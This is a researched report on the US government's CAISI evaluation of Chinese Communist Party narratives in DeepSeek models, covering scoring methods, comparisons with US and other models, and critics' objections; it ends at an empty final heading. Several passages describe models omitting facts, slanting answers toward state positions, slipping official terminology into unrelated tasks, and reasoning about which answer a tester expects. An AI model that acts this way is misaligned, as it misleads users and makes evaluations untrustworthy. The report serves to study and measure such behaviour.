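# The US government's evaluation of Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek models, and whether those narratives persist

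## What did the US government test, and how?

On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing unit, published an evaluation of three AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. It compared the DeepSeek models with four American ones on capability, cost, security and adoption. It also tested how far each model repeats Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives, meaning statements that match an official Party position and that CAISI judges inaccurate or misleading. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the US models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the evaluation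 the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading US models.

CAISI tested the models as DeepSeek had released them, so its figures don't show whether the narratives persist when other developers retrain those models or use them to build new ones. People often treat the claim that they do persist as part of CAISI's finding.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese content rules

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1, released in January 2025; an update called R1-0528, released in May; and V3.1, released in August. DeepSeek became widely known when it launched R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a chatbot app that January. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* recalls the technology industry's shock that a model trained so cheaply performed so well. R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, the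 billions of numbers set in training that determine how it responds, and run or alter the model on their own machines. Other companies can offer it too. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich testified to Congress that R1 and V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, were available through Microsoft's Azure cloud and the code-sharing site GitHub.

Companies that offer AI to the Chinese public must keep its output within political limits. The central rules date from 2023. The Washington Times (2025) reported a directive from that year requiring AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the TechCrunch article *DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds* cites a ban on content that "damages the unity of the country and social harmony". *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) lists older internet laws, including the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and content provisions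 of 2020, under which companies must filter content or face penalties.

Chinese institutions also measure compliance. In early 2024, a research academy under the industry ministry developed an "AI Safety Benchmark" of 400,000 Chinese prompts. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) lists political correctness and lawfulness among the benchmark's subjects. Both governments therefore test Chinese models on politics, and presumably many answers that pass one government's test would fail the other's.

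### Filters, weights and refusals

A developer can meet such rules by filtering the company's own app or online service, or by changing the model itself. A filter is separate software that inspects the user's question or the model's reply and blocks or replaces what it catches. It runs on the company's servers, so people who download the model's weights don't get it. Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on new examples, can change the weights until the model gives the wanted answers unprompted. Anyone who downloads those weights gets that behaviour too.

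In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied censorship in copies of R1 run locally rather than on DeepSeek's servers. As Ko summarizes their results, R1 showed censorship-like behaviour on politically charged questions in several languages, which suggests that the behaviour came from choices made in training and not from a filter alone.

Official positions can also enter the weights without deliberate fine-tuning. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies showing that government control of the media already affects what models write, through the text they learn from. DeepSeek says, in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, that it trained R1's base model only on plain web pages and e-books. If those pages include a good deal of Chinese state media, the model could have absorbed Party positions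 without anyone at DeepSeek intending to teach them. CAISI's test scores only answers, so it cannot distinguish this cause from deliberate fine-tuning.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It differs from fine-tuning, although developers often combine the two. Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* gives the example of training a model on a larger model's responses to certain questions. Fine-tuning R1 starts with all of its weights and adjusts them, whereas distilling R1 into another model passes on only what appears in R1's answers, so the student's training data may include R1's mathematics but nothing about Taiwan. Either method produces what can be called a derivative model of R1.

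The last distinction is between refusing to answer and replying with an official position. Ko draws on earlier research that separates "hard" censorship, or complete refusal, from "soft" censorship, in which the model evades or deflects. Neither category quite covers a fluent and apparently helpful answer that takes the Party's side. English writers translate the Party's own term for the underlying policy as "information guidance." The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* defines it as shaping and directing public opinion by manipulating content, as opposed to simple reactive censorship.

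China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) gives an example about the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, in which shoddily built schools collapsed and thousands of children died. The authorities promoted a story of solidarity in the face of an unavoidable natural disaster and suppressed the phrase "man-made disaster". When the researchers asked R1 in Chinese how many schoolchildren had died in those buildings, it answered within the official framing rather than refusing, so a test that counted only refusals would not have detected the framing.

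### Why the government ran the test

CAISI had been using that name for only a few months. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the department's AI Safety Institute into the new center. FedScoop saw the change as a move away from the word "safety" and toward rapid development that left the center's main role largely unchanged. NIST (2025) described the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Its name changed again after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

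NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists tasks for the center that are in some tension. The center assesses the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, and looks for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in the adversary systems. It is also meant to help ensure US dominance of international standards.

The US government took an interest in DeepSeek's politics well before September. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP accused the company in *DeepSeek Unmasked* of relying on a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". In July, Reuters obtained a memo about tests that the State and Commerce Departments had been running without publicity; The Standard in Hong Kong published the story as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. Officials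 gave models including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 standardized lists of questions in Chinese and English. They scored whether a model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points.

According to the memo, the Chinese models were significantly more likely than US ones to support Beijing's positions, such as its claims in the South China Sea. R1 often answered questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown with stock phrases about "stability and social harmony". A State Department official told Reuters that the government might publish the results as a warning.

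The September evaluation does not appear to be that publication, although CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and the two designs look alike. The Reuters story does not mention CAISI, and CAISI's announcement traces the evaluation to America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025. The plan directs CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. According to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site and a relatively weak source, the plan also asked specifically for tests of alignment with state narratives. CAISI was therefore acting on instructions when it looked for the political behaviour.

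### The narrative test step by step

The test uses 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The questions are free-response, so the model answers in its own words instead of choosing from a list. This format suits the test because information guidance works through emphasis and omission, which multiple-choice questions would mostly hide.

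CAISI asked the questions in English and in Chinese. The choice of language can change the results a great deal, and in either direction. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes a study by SpeechMap, a project that compares how models handle controversial subjects. SpeechMap put 50 China-sensitive questions to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish, and the models leaned further toward the state's position in Chinese. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, found the reverse on the narrower subject of Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek Chat passed five of his ten prompts in Chinese and only one in English. Ten prompts are very few, and Ko marked the answers himself, with a second reviewer for the doubtful ones, but the difference is enough reason not to assume that results in one language hold in the other.

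CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's weights instead of using the company's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This was probably the most useful choice in the test's design, because it means the results came from the weights and not from a filter in the app. CAISI's report accordingly describes the filtering as "built directly into DeepSeek models", in a passage that CryptoRank quotes. DeepSeek's own app may impose further restrictions that the test did not capture.

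The US reference models were a less uniform group: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Only gpt-oss has public weights, so CAISI must have accessed the other three through their developers' services, with any filters applied there, or by special arrangement.

CAISI explained its scoring most clearly in December 2025, when it applied an enlarged version of the test to a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question from the dataset. In other words, each question comes with a list of talking points, and the grader checks the answer against the list.

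An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a question about the Hong Kong protests of 2019 has five listed talking points, one of them that foreign governments organized the protests. An answer that agrees with this point and with none of the other four scores 1/5, or 20%. Suppose that a second question has four listed points and the model's answer agrees with none of them. It scores 0%, and the model's average over the two questions is 10%. In general, if the answer to question *i* agrees with *a*ᵢ of its *t*ᵢ listed points, the score over *n* questions is

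(100 / *n*) × (*a*₁/*t*₁ + *a*₂/*t*₂ + … + *a*ₙ/*t*ₙ).

A model could therefore score 10% by agreeing with every listed point on a tenth of the questions and none on the rest, or by agreeing with one point in ten on every question. Under CAISI's December definition, a 10% score does not mean that one answer in ten contains propaganda. Some press accounts blur this, including TechRepublic's, which presents the scores as percentages of responses.

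Taken literally, the definition gives a model that refuses to answer a score of 0%, because it agrees with no talking point. A model that answers frankly and accurately gets the same score. Yet CAISI labels its December chart a "censorship evaluation" in which higher means more censored, so on this reading a model that refused every question would be rated the least censored.

CAISI may have dealt with this by scoring refusals separately. Neither of its two web announcements addresses the point, but the December one refers readers to Section 7 of the full technical report, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, for the method. Other testers have stated their approach. The officials behind the July memo scored engagement separately. In Ko's benchmark, a model fails a prompt if it replies evasively or returns an error message that indicates a filter.

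The announcements also don't identify who wrote the talking points, or who or what graded the answers. CAISI says it built some of the evaluation's private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but doesn't say whether the narrative questions were among them. Both omissions make it harder to judge how reliable the score is. Whoever wrote the talking points decided which Party positions count as inaccurate or misleading, and that is easier to decide for a death toll than for a territorial claim.

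Grading the answers also takes judgement. An answer may report that Beijing regards Taiwan as a province and then explain why others disagree, and the grader has to decide whether that counts as agreeing with Beijing. SpeechMap had an AI model sort each response into one of three categories. Ko automatically failed any answer containing a telltale phrase from a list, such as "sacred territory" or "reunification of the motherland", and kept human review for milder wording such as "peaceful reunification". A phrase list is easy for others to reproduce, but it would also fail an answer that quotes a phrase in order to reject it.

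CAISI expanded the test for its December evaluation, adding questions, "narrative flags" (apparently the items that the grader looks for), and two languages, Spanish and Arabic. It warns that the December scores are not directly comparable with those in the September report. The fourfold figure comes from the smaller September version, whose results Daily Security Review describes as preliminary and limited to the domains tested.

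## How did the DeepSeek versions compare with each other and with US models?

The fourfold figure is a ratio of two small percentages that NIST's announcement doesn't give. TechRepublic, a trade publication, reported that V3.1, the newest of the three DeepSeek models, scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the US reference models. CAISI defines the score as the average share of the listed talking points that a model's answers agreed with. TechRepublic gave no scores for R1 or R1-0528.

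The V3.1 scores don't quite match the headline ratio of four to one. In English, V3.1 scored about twice as high as the US models. In Chinese, it scored four times as high if the US figure was 3%, and six times as high if it was 2%. NIST's announcement doesn't explain how CAISI combined models and languages into one ratio. CAISI may have averaged all three DeepSeek models over both languages. If the US models averaged 2.5%, the DeepSeek models would then need to average 10%. That is plausible, because V3.1 averaged 8.5% and CAISI later described R1-0528 as more censored than V3.1. TechRepublic's figures are therefore consistent with the headline but don't confirm it.

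On those assumptions, the fourfold ratio corresponds to a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Scores of 80% and 20% would also have a ratio of four, but a gap of 60 points. If 100 of these questions had ten listed talking points each, V3.1 would agree with about 50 of the 1,000 talking points in English and 120 in Chinese, and a US model would agree with 20 to 30.

The ratio helps someone choose between two models for the same job, such as a publisher who wants Chinese-language answers about modern history. The percentages better indicate how much correction those answers will need. Neither measures how often these narratives appear in everyday use, because every test question is about China. People who use DeepSeek to write code presumably encounter them far less often.

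With only 190 questions, chance could also affect the scores. If every answer scored either 0% or 100%, the case with the most random variation, the standard error (the typical error from using a limited sample of questions) would be about 1.6 points on a score of 5% and 2.4 points on a score of 12%. The real errors are probably smaller, since answers can earn partial scores and all the models answered the same questions. Even so, the English gap of two or three points could partly reflect which questions CAISI happened to pick. The Chinese gap of nine or ten points is too large to explain that way. Daily Security Review reported that CAISI found the censorship in both languages, but these figures support that finding much more strongly for Chinese than for English.

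### The December test of Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published more narrative scores in December 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI had released the month before. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and NIST described the model's censorship in Spanish and Arabic as minimal. R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

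The models CAISI had tested by then included V3.1, which came out three months after R1-0528. So on CAISI's evidence, DeepSeek's models did not become steadily more censored with each release.

We can't conclude that R1-0528, at 26% in Chinese, was about twice as censored as V3.1, at 12%, because CAISI added questions and talking points between the September and December tests. If a model averages 12% on 190 questions, and testers add another 190 on touchier subjects, where it averages 40%, its overall score rises to 26% even though the model hasn't changed. Adding milder questions would lower the score.

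Adding talking points to a single question can have the same effect. An answer that agrees with one of five listed points scores 20%. If the testers add a sixth point and the same answer agrees with it too, the score rises to 33%. Scores can be safely compared within the December set or within the September set, but a difference between the two sets could come from the models or from the questions.

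Kimi's scores differed almost fourfold between Chinese and English, roughly the same ratio as the reported gap between DeepSeek and the US models. A single score for a Chinese model can therefore mislead, because someone who asks Kimi political questions in Arabic would see very little of the CCP narrative that someone asking in Chinese would.

### The trend across DeepSeek's versions

SpeechMap's 50 China-sensitive questions provide an outside check on how the versions rank. A response counted as "complete" if it gave enough information to answer the question, rather than evading or refusing it. According to China Media Project, V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions in Chinese, the original R1 to 30%, and R1-0528 to only 2%, or one question.

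| Model | Release | CAISI, September 2025 (English / Chinese) | CAISI, December 2025 (English / Chinese) | SpeechMap, complete answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | – | – | 52% |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | – | – | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | – | – / about 26% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 5% / 12% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | – | 7% / about 26% | – |
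| US reference models | various | 2–3% | – | – |

*The September scores come from TechRepublic, the December scores from NIST and the SpeechMap results from China Media Project. A dash means that these accounts state no figure. In the CAISI columns a higher number means more agreement with Party talking points; in the SpeechMap column a higher number means more openness.*

Both tests place R1-0528 among the more censored models, but SpeechMap's result suggests near-total censorship in Chinese, while CAISI's score means that the model didn't agree with about three quarters of the listed talking points. The two results are compatible because a model can dodge a question with a few slogans, which SpeechMap would label evasive, and still agree with only one or two of the points on CAISI's list.

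The style of the answers changed too. China Media Project had found the original R1 fairly subtle. It left out certain facts, avoided sensitive terms or dismissed criticism as bias. R1-0528 tended to recite Party positions, for example that Tibet is "an inalienable part of China". When the researchers asked it in Chinese about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, it replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. It answered the same question in detail in English.

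When SpeechMap asked questions in English, it found R1-0528 slightly more open than R1, so the claim that DeepSeek's update was more censored should be limited to questions asked in Chinese. Territorial claims were an exception, as both versions asserted in English that Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India administers, has belonged to China since ancient times.

China Media Project attributes the tightening to DeepSeek's success. The company's founder met China's premier in January 2025 and attended a symposium with Xi Jinping in February, and by the end of that month 72 local governments were adapting its models. An upgrade to V3 released within weeks was more evasive than the original. This explanation may well be right for R1-0528, but it fits the earlier drop from 52% to 30% less well, because DeepSeek released R1 before most of that attention. Something in the training that turned V3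 into R1 could have caused the first drop without any new political pressure.

A model that repeats more slogans is not necessarily more persuasive. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high because they worried less about open censorship than about answers that look balanced but can carry official talking points or anti-American sentiment. Casual users are unlikely to notice these, especially if they don't know how Chinese state media usually phrase things. If such answers are the main danger, the original R1 could mislead a foreign reader more effectively than its blunter successor, even with a lower score on a test of censorship.

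### CAISI's later evaluations and the dispute over publication

CAISI's published narrative scores for DeepSeek stop with the 2025 models. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics and cost, but included no narrative scores. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models.

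The same is true of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which examines a model from another Chinese company. It measures refusals only of requests for help with cyberattacks and of sensitive questions about biology. It is unclear from the two documents whether CAISI ran the narrative test on these models without publishing the results, or did not run it.

On June 9, between the two evaluations, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government put a new executive order into effect. That order, signed a week earlier, set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models.

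Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on June 26, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He cited its work on DeepSeek's security flaws as an example of why publication is valuable. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8 but quotes a share value from July 17, so CAISI released at least one report more than five weeks after the Journal's story.

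The center then seems to have stopped publishing reports. Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. By then the center had no permanent leader, and officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics told the Associated Press they feared political interference with the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and prominence.

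None of this explains why the narrative scores are missing. The V4 Pro evaluation came out on May 1, more than a month before the reported instruction, and it would be a guess to say that the instruction affected what the GLM-5.2 assessment contained.

### Newer models in the Vals AI study

The more recent evidence comes from outside the government. In October, Ozerov (2026) published *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a large comparison for Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. He asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of free-response questions in several languages and scored each model from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China).

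His definition of a pro-China answer is broader than CAISI's. It covers agreement with official positions, but also favourable descriptions of the Chinese government and support for government authority as a matter of principle, so an answer could count as pro-China without being inaccurate or misleading.

Ozerov's main chart appears to list 25 models from most to least pro-China. R1 ranks first and the much newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks fifth, behind recent models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. If that reading is right, DeepSeek's newer model is less pro-China than R1, and the company no longer stands out among Chinese developers. Chinese models don't all rank above those from other countries. Solar Pro 4, a South Korean model, ranks above several Chinese ones, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranks above the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro.

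The comparison between R1 and V4.1 Flash depends partly on how refusals are counted. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model refuses political questions at a high rate, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions. His chart lets readers count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out.

How refusals are scored can change a model's average a good deal. A model that refuses 40 questions out of 100, gives pro-China answers to 36 and gives critical answers to 24 would average +0.12 if refusals count as 0, +0.20 if they are left out, and +0.52 if each counts as +1. The best choice depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone worried about absorbing false claims might reasonably count a refusal as neutral, since it makes no claim and the user can see that an answer is missing, but someone worried about access to information would want to count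 it against the model.

Most models here, including the American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, but the differences were much larger in the Chinese models. CAISI's figures for V3.1 and Kimi show a similar pattern.

Ozerov also varied the setting, and CAISI's announcements do not mention any similar test. Telling Chinese models that a company in the United States was using them generally made their answers less pro-China. Running them in an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks on a computer, seemed to have the same effect. Refusals and endorsements both typically fell. Scores from a question-and-answer test may therefore not apply to a business that uses a DeepSeek model as a coding agent.

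Requiring a yes or no answer also sometimes changed Ozerov's results substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected. Free-response questions, which CAISI also used, seem less likely to prompt such reasoning.

In a separate test, Ozerov gave models routine tasks that touched on politics only indirectly. Some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. A user who had asked for something else could easily pass such wording on without noticing, and a test made up of direct political questions would not detect it.

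## Which objections to the test and its framing hold?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford calls CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". He believes the government wanted to protect American companies from a free competitor. Hartford develops "uncensored" models, which refuse fewer requests than ordinary ones.

Much of his essay argues that DeepSeek's weights contain no spyware or backdoors, but NIST did not claim in its announcement that they do. He also accuses NIST of blurring the distinction between DeepSeek's app, which sends the user's words to servers in China, and downloaded weights, which send nothing. That objection doesn't apply to the narrative test, because CAISI ran downloaded weights. His other complaints are more relevant to the test.

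### Private questions and missing models

Hartford says that CAISI used secret benchmarks, which nobody else can reproduce. He appears to be right about the narrative test. NIST describes a mixture of public and private benchmarks, and CAISI does not seem to have published the 190 questions or their talking points, either in September 2025 or when it expanded the set that December. Winsome Marketing's blog adds that the report doesn't explain how CAISI judged accuracy. That may be overstated, since NIST refers readers to a methodology section in the full report.

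There is a decent reason to keep test questions private, since published questions can end up in training data and a developer could teach a model to pass. But CAISI could release 20 of them, with the talking points and some graded answers, so that outsiders could see how strict the grading was. Without a sample, it is hard to put much weight on the exact ratio of four to one. The direction of the result is more reliable, because researchers who publish their questions have found it too.

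Hartford also asks why CAISI left out other open models such as Llama, Mistral and Falcon. CAISI did include one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which he describes elsewhere in the essay as easy to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety rules), but one open-weight model is a thin comparison. He suspects that open models generally have fewer safety layers than closed ones. That might explain some of the jailbreaking results, but it doesn't explain why a model would repeat Beijing's view of Tibet.

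Llama and Mistral both differed from DeepSeek when other researchers tested them on related questions. Lim and Röttger (2026) found in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* that Llama 3.3 wrote wholly positive text about China-related issues in 16.7% of its Chinese responses, compared with 30.2% for DeepSeek V3. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) found in *Do language models favor their home countries?* that DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping significantly higher than Mistral did.

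### Do American models favour the United States?

Hartford's best point is that CAISI never tested US models for US bias. Every narrative question was about China, so the test could not have detected such bias.

Lim and Röttger came closer to the test he wanted. They drew 30 issues about China from American news outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese ones, using 13,374 articles in all. They put each issue into 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings and two languages, that made 36,000 prompts per model. An AI grader sorted the responses by stance. The researchers chose the grader from six candidates by checking them against human labels for 500 responses.

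| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11 / 33 | 31 / 18 | 22 / 11 | 27 / 8 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 12 / 40 | 22 / 33 | 21 / 18 | 24 / 16 |
| DeepSeek V3 (China) | 16 / 34 | 38 / 15 | 14 / 19 | 17 / 30 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 13 / 27 | 39 / 11 | 13 / 19 | 14 / 30 |

*Percentage of responses that were wholly or mostly positive / wholly or mostly negative, added up from Lim and Röttger's results. The rest were neutral or refusals.*

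Both American models wrote more favourably on US issues than either Chinese model, in every language the researchers used. So Hartford is right that American models also lean towards their own country.

The results for China issues resemble CAISI's. In Chinese, DeepSeek V3 was more positive than either American model. In English, the gap was small, and DeepSeek wrote negatively about China roughly as often as GPT-4o-mini.

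However, a model can take a favourable tone without making false claims, and it may write negatively about the treatment of the Uyghurs because the facts warrant it. CAISI counted only positions that it judged inaccurate or misleading, so these results don't show whether American models repeat as many falsehoods on the US government's behalf. An equivalent test would list false positions that the US government has held, such as its 2003 claim that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons, and count how often each model agreed with them. Neither CAISI nor Lim and Röttger ran such a test.

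Chang and colleagues' results also weaken the claim that models simply favour their home countries. In March 2025 they asked four models to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other models did, but it consistently rated France's Emmanuel Macron above him. Of the countries and regions in the survey, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. The model from Mistral, a French company, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, so a filter there could have affected its ratings.

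### State media and the language of the question

On average across all 60 issues, the language of the prompt changed the answers more than the developer's country did. Lim and Röttger compared sets of answers using a score that is 0 when two sets have the same mix of stances and rises as the mixes diverge. The score averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models. GPT-4o-mini wrote positively about China almost twice as often in Chinese as DeepSeek did in English.

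Waight and colleagues offer an explanation based on training data. In CulturaX, a public collection of training text, they found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These were only 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, but the share reached 24% among some of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

They then trained an older Llama model on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original model when asked in Chinese. In a separate test of commercial models, nine human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons.

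Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers suspect models pick up state propaganda through ordinary training, not through a direct effort at manipulation. Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulating OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. American models can therefore pick up Party narratives without anyone intending it, which may help explain why they did not score zero on CAISI's test.

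But the language effect can't explain the gap between DeepSeek and the US models, because CAISI questioned both in the same languages. Solomon Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, later compared nine newer models one language at a time. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

### Lutnick's statement and CAISI's disclaimers

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a contest. In NIST's announcement, he described it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said it was clear that "American AI dominates", and concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

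CAISI was much more careful than Lutnick. In passages that MeriTalk quotes, it wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model was not a claim that the model was superior "on any specific task or in general". It also called the results preliminary. Some of this is probably routine wording from a government laboratory that doesn't want to endorse products, but Lutnick still drew the kind of general conclusion that CAISI disclaimed.

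Hartford treats the political origin of the work as a reason to distrust it. The White House did ask for tests of Party talking points and censorship in its AI Action Plan, as Representative Ro Khanna (2026) notes in a letter to Lutnick. That instruction may explain why CAISI asked no matching questions about the United States. It could also have influenced which talking points CAISI put on its list, and outsiders can't rule that out because the list is unpublished.

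There is some evidence against slanted scoring. The office added Spanish and Arabic to its December test and reported that Kimi did well in both, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted to discredit Chinese AI. The academic studies, whose researchers had no such instruction, also found DeepSeek more favourable to China, at least in Chinese. On this evidence, the politics affected the choice of questions and the presentation more than the scores.

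Officials can also decide for political reasons which results the public sees. The plan told CAISI to publish its evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials wide discretion. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, complained in August 2026 that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He asked whether it would test future models for either. Khanna thinks the government is now telling the public too little, which is a different objection from Hartford's view that it should not have framed this as a security matter. If officials release only the results that suit them, the public record could mislead even if every score in it is accurate.

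### What a list of talking points misses

The China Media Project had raised the opposite worry in February 2025, seven months before CAISI's report. Alex Colville, a researcher at the project, argued that a model can practise information guidance without crossing any obvious red line. Colville said journalists were looking for the wrong thing when they tested DeepSeek mainly on Tiananmen, Taiwan and Tibet. A common view at the time was that the model's censorship was crude and easy to remove.

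One example Colville cites, from Kevin Xu, would probably do well on CAISI's test. Xu ran V3 on his own computer and asked whether Xi Jinping is a good president. The answer gave four points in Xi's favour, including economic progress and the fight against corruption. It put the criticisms in a single point, immediately followed by counterarguments. If each favourable point is defensible, none belongs on a list of inaccurate or misleading narratives, and the answer scores 0%.

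Omissions are even harder to score, because a grader who checks for agreement with listed points has nowhere to record a missing fact. For example, in R1's response about the schoolchildren killed in the Wenchuan earthquake, the written reasoning included an official estimate of 5,000 and noted that others disputed it, but the answer left the number out and assured Colville that the official statistics were rigorous.

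Colville also tried a control that CAISI could use. He asked an altered copy of R1 how many Taiwanese people identify as Taiwanese, and it answered 50–60% but then cast doubt on the polling. When he asked how many people in the UK identify as Scottish, it gave percentages without casting doubt on them. The comparison shows a slant even though the model gave the Taiwanese figure.

Colville's objection holds, although CAISI's test is better than the ones he criticized. His evidence is a handful of prompts that he interpreted himself, so it can't show how much CAISI missed.

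A larger test suggests that the amount could be substantial. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, and otherwise repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report. We can't compare those percentages directly with CAISI's, because Aleph Alpha counted unbalanced answers and CAISI counted talking points. A broader measure also has its own problem, because graders have to decide what balance means on a subject such as Xinjiang.

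### Security risk, quality defect or ordinary bias?

The House Select Committee on the CCP treats manipulated answers as one part of a "profound threat to our nation's security", alongside data collection and stolen technology. Estonia's foreign intelligence service similarly warned in its 2026 report that on questions related to Estonian security, DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers", according to Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*.

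Hartford argues that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this is not a security vulnerability. He is right in the narrow technical sense, because a vulnerability lets an attacker make a system do something its owner doesn't want, and nobody has to attack DeepSeek to get the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. But NIST lists the narratives separately from hijacking and jailbreaking, and makes the looser claim that censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

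"Ordinary bias" is also too mild a description of DeepSeek. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between restrictions that a government forces on companies and biases that models absorb from society. Hartford himself mentions that DeepSeek is subject to Chinese censorship laws. When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, its reasoning included a note to avoid commentary on domestic policies, and its answer then expressed resolute support for his leadership. That looks more like a trained rule than a bias absorbed from web pages, although the two are hard to tell apart from outside. "Ordinary bias" is a much better description of the pro-China lean that American models show when used in Chinese.

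Others see censorship as a flaw in the product. An East Asia Forum article, summarized in IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), calls it a serious limitation that leads many governments and users to distrust otherwise cheap and capable models. This view needs the least evidence, because a false answer about history is a defect whether it came from a law, a training set or a mistake.

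The security claim also requires that people read the answers, believe them and act on them in a way that does harm. CAISI tested the models but not their effect on readers. Chang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not yet directly measured whether chatting with a language model makes people believe more misinformation. But they cited an experiment in which such chats reduced belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%, so a model could plausibly also push people toward false beliefs. The danger would depend heavily on the use, and would be much greater for an Estonian official who relies on DeepSeek for a security briefing than for a programmer who uses it to fix code.

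## Do the narratives survive fine-tuning and pass to models built on DeepSeek?
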